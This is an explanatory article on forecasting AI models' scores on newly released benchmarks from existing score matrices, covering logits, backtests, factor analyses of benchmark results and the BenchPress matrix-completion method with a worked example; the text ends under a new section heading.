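# Forecasting scores on newly released AI benchmarks from the shared structure of existing results

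## What it means to forecast a benchmark that has no history

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. A model's score is its overall mark, usually a percentage. Developers now publish scores on 40 or more benchmarks with a major release, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026). Forecasters try to predict how high such scores will be months or years later. When a benchmark has several years of results, they can draw a curve through those results and extend it. They can't do this for a benchmark released last week, but researchers have already run the same models on many other benchmarks, and a model that does well on one mostly does well on the rest. Forecasters can use this pattern to estimate scores on a new benchmark from results on old ones, though it is less clear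 how much it helps.

### Scores and frontier scores

A percentage looks like the share of questions that a model got right, and often it is. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, do something else. Their benchmark has 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Each task has a baseline b, which is the reward for the working solution that the model starts from, and a ceiling c, which is an estimate of what current technology allows. A model that earns reward r on a task gets

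(r − b) / (c − b),

cut off at 0 and 1, and its benchmark score is the average over tasks. Fourteen models had scores at the launch in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 came top with 54.6% and Inkling came last with 1.1%. Cole and colleagues add that some of the ceilings may be out of reach, so a forecaster who expects scores to approach 100% is leaning on those estimates as well as on AI progress.

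The scoring rule can matter as much as the tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts. On single tries, the top five models got 96% to 98% right. The same five got 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and across a family of four closely related prompts. A forecast for this benchmark therefore needs to specify which score it predicts.

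Forecasters mostly care about the frontier score, the best score that any model has reached by a given date. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) say in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that this score matters because the best models determine what people can automate at a given time and are the most likely to bring new risks. The frontier score also depends on elicitation, the effort people put into prompts, tools and computing to get the most out of a model. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software development, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple set-up that Pimpale and colleagues used, and 62.2% with the best public set-up known to use the same model.

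At launch, OWE-Bench had a frontier score of 54.6% and no earlier one. Plotting the launch scores against the models' release dates is a weak substitute for a history. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 29.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6%, so a straight line puts the next version at about 80%, but that line rests on only two scores, which may not be comparable. Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a frontier model got two-thirds of the way from baseline to ceiling, and they calibrated the difficulty on four models, including Fable 5.1 but not Fable 5.2. They warn that this kind of filtering can bias comparisons against the models used for it, so part of the 25-point jump may come from how they chose the tasks.

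If forecasters wait until a benchmark has enough results to extrapolate, there may not be much of the curve left to forecast. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) concludes that prediction "requires some pre-existing progress", because the results of weak models give little indication of when a steep rise will start. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months.

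### The score matrix

The raw material for borrowing from other benchmarks is a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Here is an invented one, with scores in per cent:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Science | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (oldest) | 40 | 25 | 50 | |
| Birch | 60 | 42 | 66 | |
| Cedar | 75 | | 78 | |
| Dogwood (newest) | 88 | 74 | 87 | 12 |

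Nobody has run Cedar on the coding test, but it scores roughly halfway between Birch and Dogwood on maths and science, so a sensible estimate for coding is about 58%. Cedar is weaker than Dogwood on the other tests, so it will probably score below 12% on the new test in the last column, but we can't tell from the table whether it would score 10% or 1%.

Real score matrices are larger and much emptier. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled only 7.6% of the cells. They merged near-duplicates and kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. That left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which filled 23.3% of the cells. Their August 2026 update has 129 models and 253 benchmarks, with 15.0% of the cells filled. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which filled about a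 fifth of the cells.

Scores are heavily concentrated among popular models and popular benchmarks, so the gaps are not random. The filter adds another bias because it excludes benchmarks with few scores. A benchmark with seven, for example, is left out of the 84-by-133 matrix. Accuracy figures from that matrix therefore apply to benchmarks that had already gained some adoption, which a test in its first week usually hasn't.

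### Logits

Many of the methods that work on such a table first transform the percentages, because a five-point gain means much more near the top of the scale than in the middle. Going from 94% to 99%, for example, removes five-sixths of a model's errors. The usual transformation is the logit, log(s/(1−s)), where s is the score as a fraction and log is the natural logarithm. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has a logit of 2.20, and 99% has a logit of 4.60, so the nine points from 90% to 99% are a larger gap in logits than the forty from 50% to 90%. Logits are symmetric around 50%, so 10% has a logit of −2.20. A method can fit straight lines in logits and convert the answer back to a score, which will always lie between 0% and 100%.

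Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite logit, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos move them slightly inwards before taking logits. This is harmless for most of an established matrix, but less so for a hard new test on which several models score zero. Replacing 0% with 1% gives a logit of −4.6, while replacing it with 0.1% gives −6.9, and this choice can affect the fit more than the data do.

### Error measures and backtests

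Suppose five predictions miss by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 30 points. The median absolute error is the middle value, 3 points. The mean absolute error is 8 points. The root mean squared error (RMSE), which squares the misses, averages them and takes the square root, is 13.6 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report medians because a few large misses would otherwise dominate. That is reasonable for describing typical accuracy, but a forecaster may care most about the miss of 30. Pimpale and colleagues report RMSE, and Epoch AI reported mean absolute error, so their figures are not directly comparable with medians.

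The choice of which scores to hide from the method also matters. In a backtest, researchers fit the method on data up to a past date and check its predictions against later results. Pimpale and colleagues split 38 models into four groups by release date and predicted each group after the first from all the earlier ones. Epoch AI's earlier test split models by computing power instead. It fitted S-shaped curves to the smaller models' scores and predicted the larger models' scores with a mean absolute error of 6 points across a tenfold increase in compute.

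The headline figure from Zeng and Papailiopoulos, a median absolute error of 4.6 points, comes from a less strict test. They hid half of each model's scores at random, so their method could use results from 2026 to fill in a score from 2024. That is fair for completing a table, but a forecaster in 2024 would not have had the later results.

### Three prediction tasks

People use "predicting benchmark scores" for at least three different jobs, and accuracy on one says little about accuracy on another.

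Predicting a new model's score on an old benchmark means filling in a new row of the matrix. For example, a developer releases a fifth model, Elm, somebody runs it on the maths test, and we want to predict its coding score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this on 27 models, predicting each model's scores from the results of models released before it and a few of its own scores. The median absolute error was 9.20 points with one of the model's own scores, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The last figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because they counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores in the matrix. When ten are revealed, the median of the 21 errors is the smallest error among the eleven scores that were actually predicted. This probably explains why its reported error is only 0.5 points, compared with 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5,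 which has 79 scores.

Predicting existing models' scores on a new benchmark means filling in a new column. In the invented table, that means estimating how Alder, Birch and Cedar would score on the new test. The closest test of this is in an appendix by Zeng and Papailiopoulos. They took 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores each, left only some of the scores in the column visible, and predicted ten of the hidden ones. The median absolute error was 5.83 points with five visible scores and 4.69 with twenty. The uncertainty around individual predictions was large. With five visible scores, a range meant to contain the true score 80% of the time typically spanned 32 points, such as from 30% to 62%. They did not test fewer than five visible scores, and all 23 benchmarks were already widely used.

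The forecaster's task is harder than either, since it combines a new column with rows that do not exist yet. To predict Elm's score on the new test before Elm is built, a forecaster has to estimate both how capable Elm will be and how scores on the test depend on capability. Pimpale and colleagues tested a way to make the first estimate. They projected a general measure of capability from release dates and converted it into benchmark scores, with an RMSE of 8.2 points on frontier models, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates. But they fitted the conversion using earlier models' scores on the same six benchmarks, and a new test has no such scores.

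Most published accuracy figures are for predicting the scores of new models (new rows in the table) or cells scattered through the table, largely because running evaluations costs money and developers would like to skip some of them. For example, *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tests its method on benchmark scores by holding out about a tenth of the models at a time, but it never holds out a benchmark. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) divides earlier work into filling in cells of the matrix and estimating a model's full score from its answers to a small part of a test. The second kind is cheap and useful, but it requires access to the model to collect those answers, so it can't be used for a model that is still a year away.

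### No scores and early scores

A new benchmark may have no scores or a few early scores, which are results available at release, usually from models that its creators tested. This difference matters a lot for any method that works from the matrix. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method first subtracts each column's average and divides by its standard deviation. An empty column has neither, and a column with one score has an average but no usable standard deviation. Ho and colleagues describe each benchmark by two numbers, its difficulty and how fast scores rise around that difficulty, and a single score is not enough to estimate both.

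When a benchmark has no scores yet, a forecaster has to rely on side information, meaning anything other than scores on it. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 written descriptions of tests, with the names removed, and asked it to predict the scores that papers had reported for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Its predictions for results from 2025 were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for guessing the overall mean every time. The descriptions clearly help, but an average error of 14.8 points is too large to separate a moderately hard test from a very hard one.

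Early scores are useful, but they are not a fair sample. Benchmark authors tend to test the strong models of the day and often select tasks that those models fail. OWE-Bench includes 26 of the roughly 400 tasks that passed its automated checks. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Ho and colleagues see this effect in their own fits. Their newest benchmarks have few high scores, so most of the data sit on the flat bottom of the S-curve and the estimated difficulty is probably too high. A forecaster who used those estimates without correcting them would expect slower progress than is likely.

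Where early scores fall may matter more than how many there are. The fourteen scores on OWE-Bench range from 1.1% to 54.6%, which shows at least how the test separates weak models from strong ones. Five scores between 96% and 98% show very little about how a test does this.

A forecaster can instead estimate a score without the matrix, by reading the questions and judging how hard they will be for the models of the next year or two.

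## Whether benchmark scores reduce to a few factors

Forecasting from a matrix of existing scores requires the benchmarks to have something in common. Since 2023, researchers have checked this on very different collections of models and benchmarks, and most have found one large factor that looks like general capability. They disagree about whether a second or third factor is real. Some also conclude that a few factors can predict missing scores because those factors explain most of the variance, but explaining variance is not enough to support that conclusion.

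### Rank, factors and principal components

A score matrix has rank r if r is the smallest number of terms for which the formula

s(m, b) = u₁(m)·v₁(b) + u₂(m)·v₂(b) + … + uᵣ(m)·vᵣ(b)

gives every score exactly. Each u is a number that belongs to the model m, and each v is a number that belongs to the benchmark b. At rank 1, one number per model and one per benchmark would reproduce the whole table. Real scores contain noise, so researchers who call a table "rank 2" mean that two terms come close.

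Each term represents one factor. The u's are the models' positions on the factors, and the v's are the benchmarks' loadings. If we standardise the scores and the factors (subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation) and the factors are uncorrelated, a loading is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor. Its square is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains, so a factor with a loading of 0.9 explains 81% of the variance.

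Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such factors in order of size. It standardises the columns and looks for the weighted sum of them that varies most across models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is PC-1. PC-2 is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with PC-1, and so on. Here is an invented example with four models and two benchmarks:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Maths, standardised | Coding, standardised | PC-1 | PC-2 |
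|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 30 | 10 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −1.90 | 0 |
| Hazel | 50 | 50 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.63 |
| Larch | 70 | 30 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Oak | 90 | 70 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.90 | 0 |

The two columns correlate at 0.8. With weights w₁ and w₂, the variance of their weighted sum is w₁² + w₂² + 2(0.8)w₁w₂, which simplifies to 1 + 1.6w₁w₂ because the squared weights add up to 1. The variance reaches its maximum of 1.8 when both weights are 0.71. Two standardised columns have a total variance of 2, so PC-1 explains 90% of it. PC-2 is the difference between the columns and explains the other 10%.

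If we reconstruct the scores from PC-1 alone, Fir's and Oak's are exactly right. Hazel and Larch both get the column averages, 60 and 40, which are 10 points off on each test. So a component can explain 90% of the variance while the reconstructed scores for half the models are still off by 10 points.

An equally weighted combination of K benchmarks has a variance of 1 + (K−1)r out of a total of K, where r is the average correlation between pairs. PC-1 explains at least that much, so the formula can be used to check published figures.

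Factor analysis is similar to PCA, but it assumes that part of each benchmark's variance, including noise, is unique to that benchmark, and it fits only the shared part. Researchers often "rotate" the factors afterwards, redrawing them so that each benchmark loads mainly on one. Rotation changes how the variance is divided among the factors, but not how well the factors together fit the scores.

### What the studies found

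In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad suite of language tests. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, or 82% together. The fit was poor with so few models. The factors correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above the first principal component would have explained at least 58% of the variance.

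*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found a single factor that explained 85% of the variance in each of two datasets. One had 1,232 models on 22 subtests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and the other had 88 models on GLUE, an older suite of language tasks. Ilić started with 60 subtests for the first dataset and dropped 38 because too many models scored near chance, a filter that would also exclude hard new benchmarks.

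Ilić and Gignac's follow-up, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), found a lower figure, with the general factor explaining 66% of the variance across 12 tests. It used 591 of 3,862 leaderboard models, after removing near copies and similar entries. (Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute the 85% to this study, but it comes from the earlier one.) In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto ran a principal component analysis on 77 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) and eight kinds of benchmark. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%.

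These studies mostly used multiple-choice and short-answer tests that are now old. Greg Burnham analysed a more varied set in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), using the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch's single scale of capability. He kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores from similar cases. The first principal component (PC-1) explained only about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the largest were on science, coding and maths tests.

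Burnham's second component was barely larger than the second component of random data of the same shape. It had positive weights on tests in which a model works as an agent, such as operating a computer or doing simulated office work, and negative weights on video, visual reasoning and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

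Epoch AI also computed rank correlations, which compare the order of the models and ignore the size of the gaps between their scores. Across 15 benchmarks, with at least five shared models for every pair, the median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, a surprisingly small difference. One paragraph of the analysis swaps these last two figures, but its summary and Epoch AI's newsletter both give them in this order. Similarly, when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every benchmark in the same category as the one they were predicting, the errors did not change significantly. The errors did get worse when they removed the benchmarks that correlated with the target at 0.85 or more, so closely correlated benchmarks help prediction whatever their subject.

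*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses newer models. It covers 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance in scores. Every benchmark has a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

To test how many factors best predict missing scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the scores in a matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, then predicted them using one factor, then two, then more. The error was lowest with two factors, both in raw scores and in logits. In four smaller tables with no missing scores, one component explained 78% to 90% of the variance and two together explained 91% to 98%. All 133 benchmarks load on the first factor with the same sign. The second factor separates coding and long documents from web search and competition maths.

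### Why the studies disagree on the number of factors

Researchers disagree partly about how to choose the number of factors. A common rule, parallel analysis, keeps only components larger than those in random data of the same shape. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, this rule pointed to two factors. Ilić kept one, because the two correlated at 0.8 and the second raised the variance explained only from 85.4% to 87%. In the follow-up, the rule pointed to one factor, but one factor fitted badly, so Ilić and Gignac added a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Both choices are defensible. Zeng and Papailiopoulos choose the number of factors by prediction error instead. This is better for forecasting, but it may not give the number of distinct abilities that models have.

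The factors a study finds also depend on which tests and models it includes. Burnell and colleagues included tasks that score a model on predicting the next word of a text, which the other studies left out. Training a model to follow instructions correlated with lower scores on their language-modelling factor (−0.50) and higher scores on reasoning (0.44). A single factor can't easily describe scores that move in opposite directions. Ruan and colleagues included models built specially for code, such as StarCoder, and their third component was mostly about programming.

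The ADeLe Team, who rate tasks by the abilities they demand, give a general reason for this. If nearly all models of a generation have an ability, or nearly all lack it, it produces no differences between them and can't show up as a factor. They conclude that AI evaluation needs something better than factor analysis, and offer their own method. A forecaster needn't reject factor analysis, since a pattern in scores can be useful for prediction without accurately describing abilities. But the pattern has to persist, and a new benchmark may well test an ability that current models all lack.

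### From variance explained to prediction

Variance explained is an average over benchmarks already in the table. If the models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points and the factors explain a share R² of their variance, the RMSE of the fit is 20√(1−R²) points. That is about 6 points when R² is 90%, 10 points at 75% and 14 points at 50%.

A single factor fits some benchmarks much less well than the average. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a loading of only 0.57 on the general factor in Ilić's main analysis, so the factor explained about a third of its variance. The correlations of single benchmarks with the ECI range from 0.46 to 0.96, even though Epoch AI uses all of them to compute it. Nobody knows in advance where in that range a new benchmark will fall.

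Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor is often little more than a proxy for model size. PCA also picks whatever explains the most variance in the tests it is given, which need not be what carries over to other tests. Kearns built a model that separates size from capability, and it predicted held-out tasks better than a PCA-based method did. But size does not fully explain the general factor. The two correlated at 0.48 in Ilić's data and 0.54 in the follow-up, although these linear correlations understate the relationship, which is curved.

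Release dates can also create correlations. Suppose four models from 2023 each score 20 or 30 on two tests, covering all four combinations, and four models from 2026 do the same with scores of 70 or 80. The two tests are uncorrelated within each year, but across all eight models they correlate at 0.96, and PC-1 explains 98% of the variance. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, so Epoch AI warns of this effect.

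In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tested how much of the structure is due to time, using 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to scores by release date and kept only the differences from the line. Date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. With the trend removed, PC-1's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, which is far more than chance would produce, and PC-2 was not significant. A straight line doesn't remove any acceleration that the benchmarks share, so 77% is probably still too high. But the leaderboard studies also suggest that time doesn't explain all of the structure, because the middle half of the models in the sample that Ilić and Gignac drew on arrived within about 100 days of each other.

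The correlations between benchmarks arise partly, but not entirely, because scores rise over time. This trend is somewhat useful for forecasting, since scores on a new benchmark will probably rise as they did on older ones, but it doesn't help distinguish two models released in the same month.

The tables without gaps are weak evidence for a different reason, which is their size. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could include many models or many benchmarks, but not both. The last column below gives the least that two components could explain in a table of that shape, whatever numbers it contained:

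| Benchmarks | Models | Explained by one component | Explained by two | Least possible for two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 50% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 29% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 33% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 40% |

With six models, subtracting the column averages leaves at most five components, so the largest two explain at least 40% of the variance even in random data, and normally a good deal more. The observed figures are much higher than the minimum, but we can't infer much about 84 models from six.

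Larger datasets make up for this in the case of the first factor, since both the 1,232 leaderboard models and the 156 newer ones point to a dominant general factor. There is less evidence for a second factor, and it comes mainly from the hidden-score test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated that test with the newest 17 models removed from the training data, predicting each one's hidden scores from older models and the other two-thirds of its own scores. The error was still lowest at rank 2 in logits, but about equal at ranks 1, 2 and 3 in raw scores. A forecaster who used only one factor would probably not lose much accuracy on a typical score.

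Methods that fill gaps in the matrix can make it look simpler than it is. Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpreted their two factors from a completed matrix in which a rank-2 fit had supplied more than three-quarters of the cells. They then checked the first factor against published scores alone, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with it. The hidden-score test also avoids treating filled-in scores as evidence, because it compares predictions only with real results. The tables used by Ilić and by Ruan and colleagues were missing less than 1% of their scores and also showed a dominant first factor.

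This addresses the concern about filling in missing scores, but not the one about selection. Every hidden score was one that somebody had chosen to publish. Developers have reasons to leave some results out, so errors on the empty cells could easily be larger than on the hidden scores, and nobody can check predictions against missing results.

Finally, the factors may change as new kinds of model arrive. Krakauer split the models by period and ran a PCA on four benchmarks within each. PC-1 explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, 80% among seven from mid-2024, and 64% among four from late 2024 onwards. He connects the fall with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He may be right, but four models are far too few to show it. Models from one period are also close in capability, and a narrower range lowers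 correlations even when the underlying relationship between the tests hasn't changed.

When Krakauer instead added models one at a time to a growing pool, the direction of PC-1 on those four benchmarks never turned by more than 0.57 degrees. When GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was included as a fifth benchmark, adding DeepSeek V3 turned it by 6.4 degrees. The general factor therefore looks fairly stable, but less so on harder tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted the newest third of their models better from the middle third than from the oldest. These results are reasons to refit the factors often and to be wary of using loadings from today's models for models two years away.

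### What a second factor does to a forecast for one lab's model

A second factor that explains little of the variance in scores can still matter a lot for particular models. If a benchmark has a standard deviation of 20 points and a loading of 0.3 on the second factor, that factor explains 9% of the variance. Ignoring it adds no error for a model that is average on the factor, but for a model two standard deviations from average, it shifts the score by 0.3 × 2 × 20 = 12 points. If one lab's models are all on the same side of the average, the errors have the same sign, and averaging over those models won't remove them.

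A second factor can also change a forecast of the frontier score. Suppose general capability alone predicts that lab A's best model will score 60% on a new test and lab B's will score 62%. A one-factor forecast of the frontier is then 62%. If the second factor adds 6 points to A's score and subtracts 6 from B's, the forecast becomes 66%, with lab A's model in the lead.

To make this adjustment, a forecaster has to know where the new test falls on the second factor, and Burnham's second factor differs somewhat from the one Zeng and Papailiopoulos found. Both have Claude models at one end and very hard maths at the other. But Burnham's analysis puts agent tasks at the Claude end, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos's puts web-search agents at the maths end. It would therefore be risky to assume that Claude models will do better on a new agent benchmark.

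A lab's models may not keep the same relative strengths either. Four of the five highest models on Zeng and Papailiopoulos's second factor are Claude models released between October 2024 and August 2025, but none of the six later Claude models in their matrix is in the top five. Removing all the other models from the same developer also made no clear difference to their predictions of a model's scores. Once a model is released, its scores on other benchmarks show its strengths, and knowing who developed it adds little. For a model that doesn't exist yet, forecasters have only the lab's earlier models to go on, and these may be a poor guide.

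Burnham describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores rise together. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability drives performance on everything, so a developer who improves it improves every score. In the "contingent" one, models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Existing benchmark results would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths. In a contingent world, scores on a new benchmark that tests a neglected skill could stay low for years while general capability climbs, then jump once a developer trains for it.

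## Filling in missing scores by matrix completion

Matrix completion uses the shared structure of a score matrix to estimate its empty cells. The idea comes from recommender systems, where the rows are people, the columns are films and the cells are ratings. Most people have rated few films, but people who agree about some films usually agree about others, so a few numbers per person and per film are enough to estimate many of the missing ratings.

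In *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied matrix completion to language models. They first tried ordinary matrix factorisation on a public leaderboard with 68 models and 16 tasks. With half the scores visible, the predicted scores gave a model exactly the right rank 10% of the time and came within two places 39% of the time. They then gathered scores for 72 models on 29 tasks, which filled 56% of the cells. On this matrix, the figures were 45% and 84%. A small neural network did better than matrix factorisation, and it improved again when they added descriptions of the models and tasks, such as a model's size and the ability that a task tests.

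In 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos published BenchPress, which uses a simpler formula to predict scores for newer models from a matrix with a much larger share of its scores missing. They chose this method after comparing 84 combinations of seven transforms and twelve prediction methods.

### How BenchPress makes a prediction

BenchPress first converts percentage scores to logits. It leaves a few other scores, such as Codeforces ratings for competitive programming, on their original scales because they aren't capped at 100.

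It then standardises each benchmark's column, using only the visible scores, which gives a value x(m, b) for model m on benchmark b.

BenchPress predicts a missing value as a sum:

x̂(m, b) = g + a(m) + c(b) + u₁(m)·v₁(b) + u₂(m)·v₂(b)

Here g is the average of all visible values. The model offset a(m) is how far the model's average lies above g, and the benchmark offset c(b) is how far the benchmark's average lies above g. The two products are a rank-2 correction for models that are better at some kinds of benchmark than others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use two factors because that gave the lowest error on hidden scores.

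Standardising sets every column's average to zero, so g and c(b) are both zero. The mean and standard deviation of a benchmark's column therefore capture its difficulty. In standardised units, the prediction is the model's average plus the correction.

BenchPress gets the offsets directly from averages. It then chooses the u's and v's that minimise

Σ [x(m, b) − g − a(m) − c(b) − u₁(m)·v₁(b) − u₂(m)·v₂(b)]² + λ·(sum of the squares of all u's and v's)

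The sum Σ adds up the squared gaps between visible scores and their predictions, so empty cells have no effect on the fit. The second part is a ridge penalty, which keeps the u's and v's small. With 84 models and 133 benchmarks, there are 434 of these numbers to fit, and some benchmarks have as few as eight scores, so without a penalty the correction could easily fit noise. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried λ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and chose 0.1.

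Finding all the u's and v's at once is awkward because the formula multiplies them together. But if the v's are fixed, finding each model's u's is an ordinary ridge regression with an exact solution. BenchPress therefore uses alternating least squares, which solves for the u's with the v's fixed, then solves for the v's in the same way with the u's fixed, and repeats. The answer can depend on the random starting values, so BenchPress averages the results from ten starts.

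Finally, it reverses the first two steps. It multiplies the prediction by the column's standard deviation, adds the column's mean, and converts the logit back to a percentage.

When a new benchmark has few scores, the penalty keeps its v's close to zero, so BenchPress mostly assumes that models will differ on it as they do on the other benchmarks. It also assumes that the average tested model is equally strong in every column. Suppose only the five strongest models have scores on a new test. Their average becomes zero for that column, although each may be a full standard deviation above average elsewhere. The offsets then make predictions for this test too high, especially for weaker models, and a correction fitted to five scores may remove only part of the error.

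### A worked example

Suppose an invented model, Rowan, has scores on four benchmarks, and we want to predict its score on a fifth, Code B. The column means and standard deviations (SD) are in logits. Each v is a benchmark's value in the current round of fitting.

| Benchmark | Rowan's score | Logit | Column mean | Column SD | Standardised | Minus Rowan's average | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
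| Maths | 82% | 1.52 | 0.71 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Web search | 60% | 0.41 | −0.29 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Long documents | 70% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Code A | 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Code B | ? | | 0.20 | 0.9 | | | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Rowan's average standardised score is 0.4. From this average alone, we would predict a standardised score of 0.4 on Code B, which is a logit of 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.56, or 64%.

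But Rowan is better at maths and web search than at long documents and coding. To measure this, we regress the column "Minus Rowan's average" on the v's. I have chosen v's whose products v₁·v₂ add up to zero over the four benchmarks, so we can work out each u separately. It is the sum of v times the remainder, divided by the sum of v² plus λ:

u₁ = 0.08 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.09

u₂ = −0.80 / (1.0 + 0.1) = −0.73

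Without the penalty, u₂ would be −0.80. The penalty matters more when there are fewer scores, because the sum of v² is then smaller.

The correction for Code B is 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.6 × (−0.73) = −0.41. This lowers the prediction from 0.4 to −0.01, which converts to a logit of 0.19, or 55%. The second factor therefore lowers this prediction by about nine percentage points. A model with an even profile would get almost no correction.

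### How accurate the predictions are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress in several ways, which correspond to different prediction tasks:

| Test | Task | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each model's scores hidden | Scattered cells in a known table | 4.6 points |
| Five selected benchmarks visible for each model | New model, old benchmarks | 3.93 points |
| 27 models, using only earlier releases and 1, 5 or 10 of the model's own scores | New model, old benchmarks, in date order | 9.20, 4.83 and 2.57 points |
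| 5 or 20 scores visible in a benchmark's column | Existing models, nearly new benchmark | 5.83 and 4.69 points |

They repeated the first test with different random splits, for about 20,000 predictions per method. Always predicting the benchmark's average in logits gave a median error of 10.0 points, and BenchPress cut that by slightly more than half. A regression on the most closely correlated benchmarks was just as accurate as BenchPress, at 4.64 points, but it produced predictions for only 84% of the hidden scores. BenchPress's main advantage over this simpler method is that it predicts all of them. Using raw percentages instead of logits raised BenchPress's error from 5.20 points to 5.95 on a separate set of validation scores.

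The 4.6-point error depends a lot on which models and benchmarks are in the table. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept all of them, however few scores they had, the error was 4.92 points. When they required at least 15 scores per model and 16 per benchmark, it was 3.83. They also tried BenchPress on two other collections. On HELM, its error was 2.87 points, compared with 4.12 for predicting each benchmark's median. On Every Eval Ever, a community store of evaluation results, its error was 2.89, compared with 7.00 for the median. BenchPress had almost the same error on both collections, but it improved on the median by 30% on HELM and 59% on Every Eval Ever. Without a baseline, we therefore can't tell much from an error figure about how much the method contributed.

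Some of the error comes from the scores themselves. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running the same benchmark with different evaluation software can change a score by more than 5 points. No method can predict these differences from a table that mixes scores from different software.

BenchPress is fairly good at ordering models. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, its completed table ordered them correctly 92.1% of the time. Across all pairs that were not exactly tied, the figure was 83.8%.

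#### Five selected benchmarks

The second test measures how well a developer could reconstruct a model's results after running only five benchmarks. The best five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard questions from many subjects), Codeforces, MMLU-Pro (a broad knowledge test) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles). They gave an error of 3.93 points, compared with 4.55 for a cheaper set of five.

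Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks one at a time, at each step adding the one that most reduced the error on the matrix. They reported the error on that same matrix, so the figure is too optimistic for a new set of models, and they warn against reading it as a held-out result. A search through 142,506 combinations of the 30 most promising benchmarks found the same five, but this only confirms that they are the best choice among those 30 for this table.

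The reported median error also includes the visible scores, counted as predictions with zero error. At most 5 × 84 = 420 of the 2,604 scores are visible. If all 420 are present, the reported median is roughly the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict, so the median error on those scores would be higher.

#### Predicting newly released models

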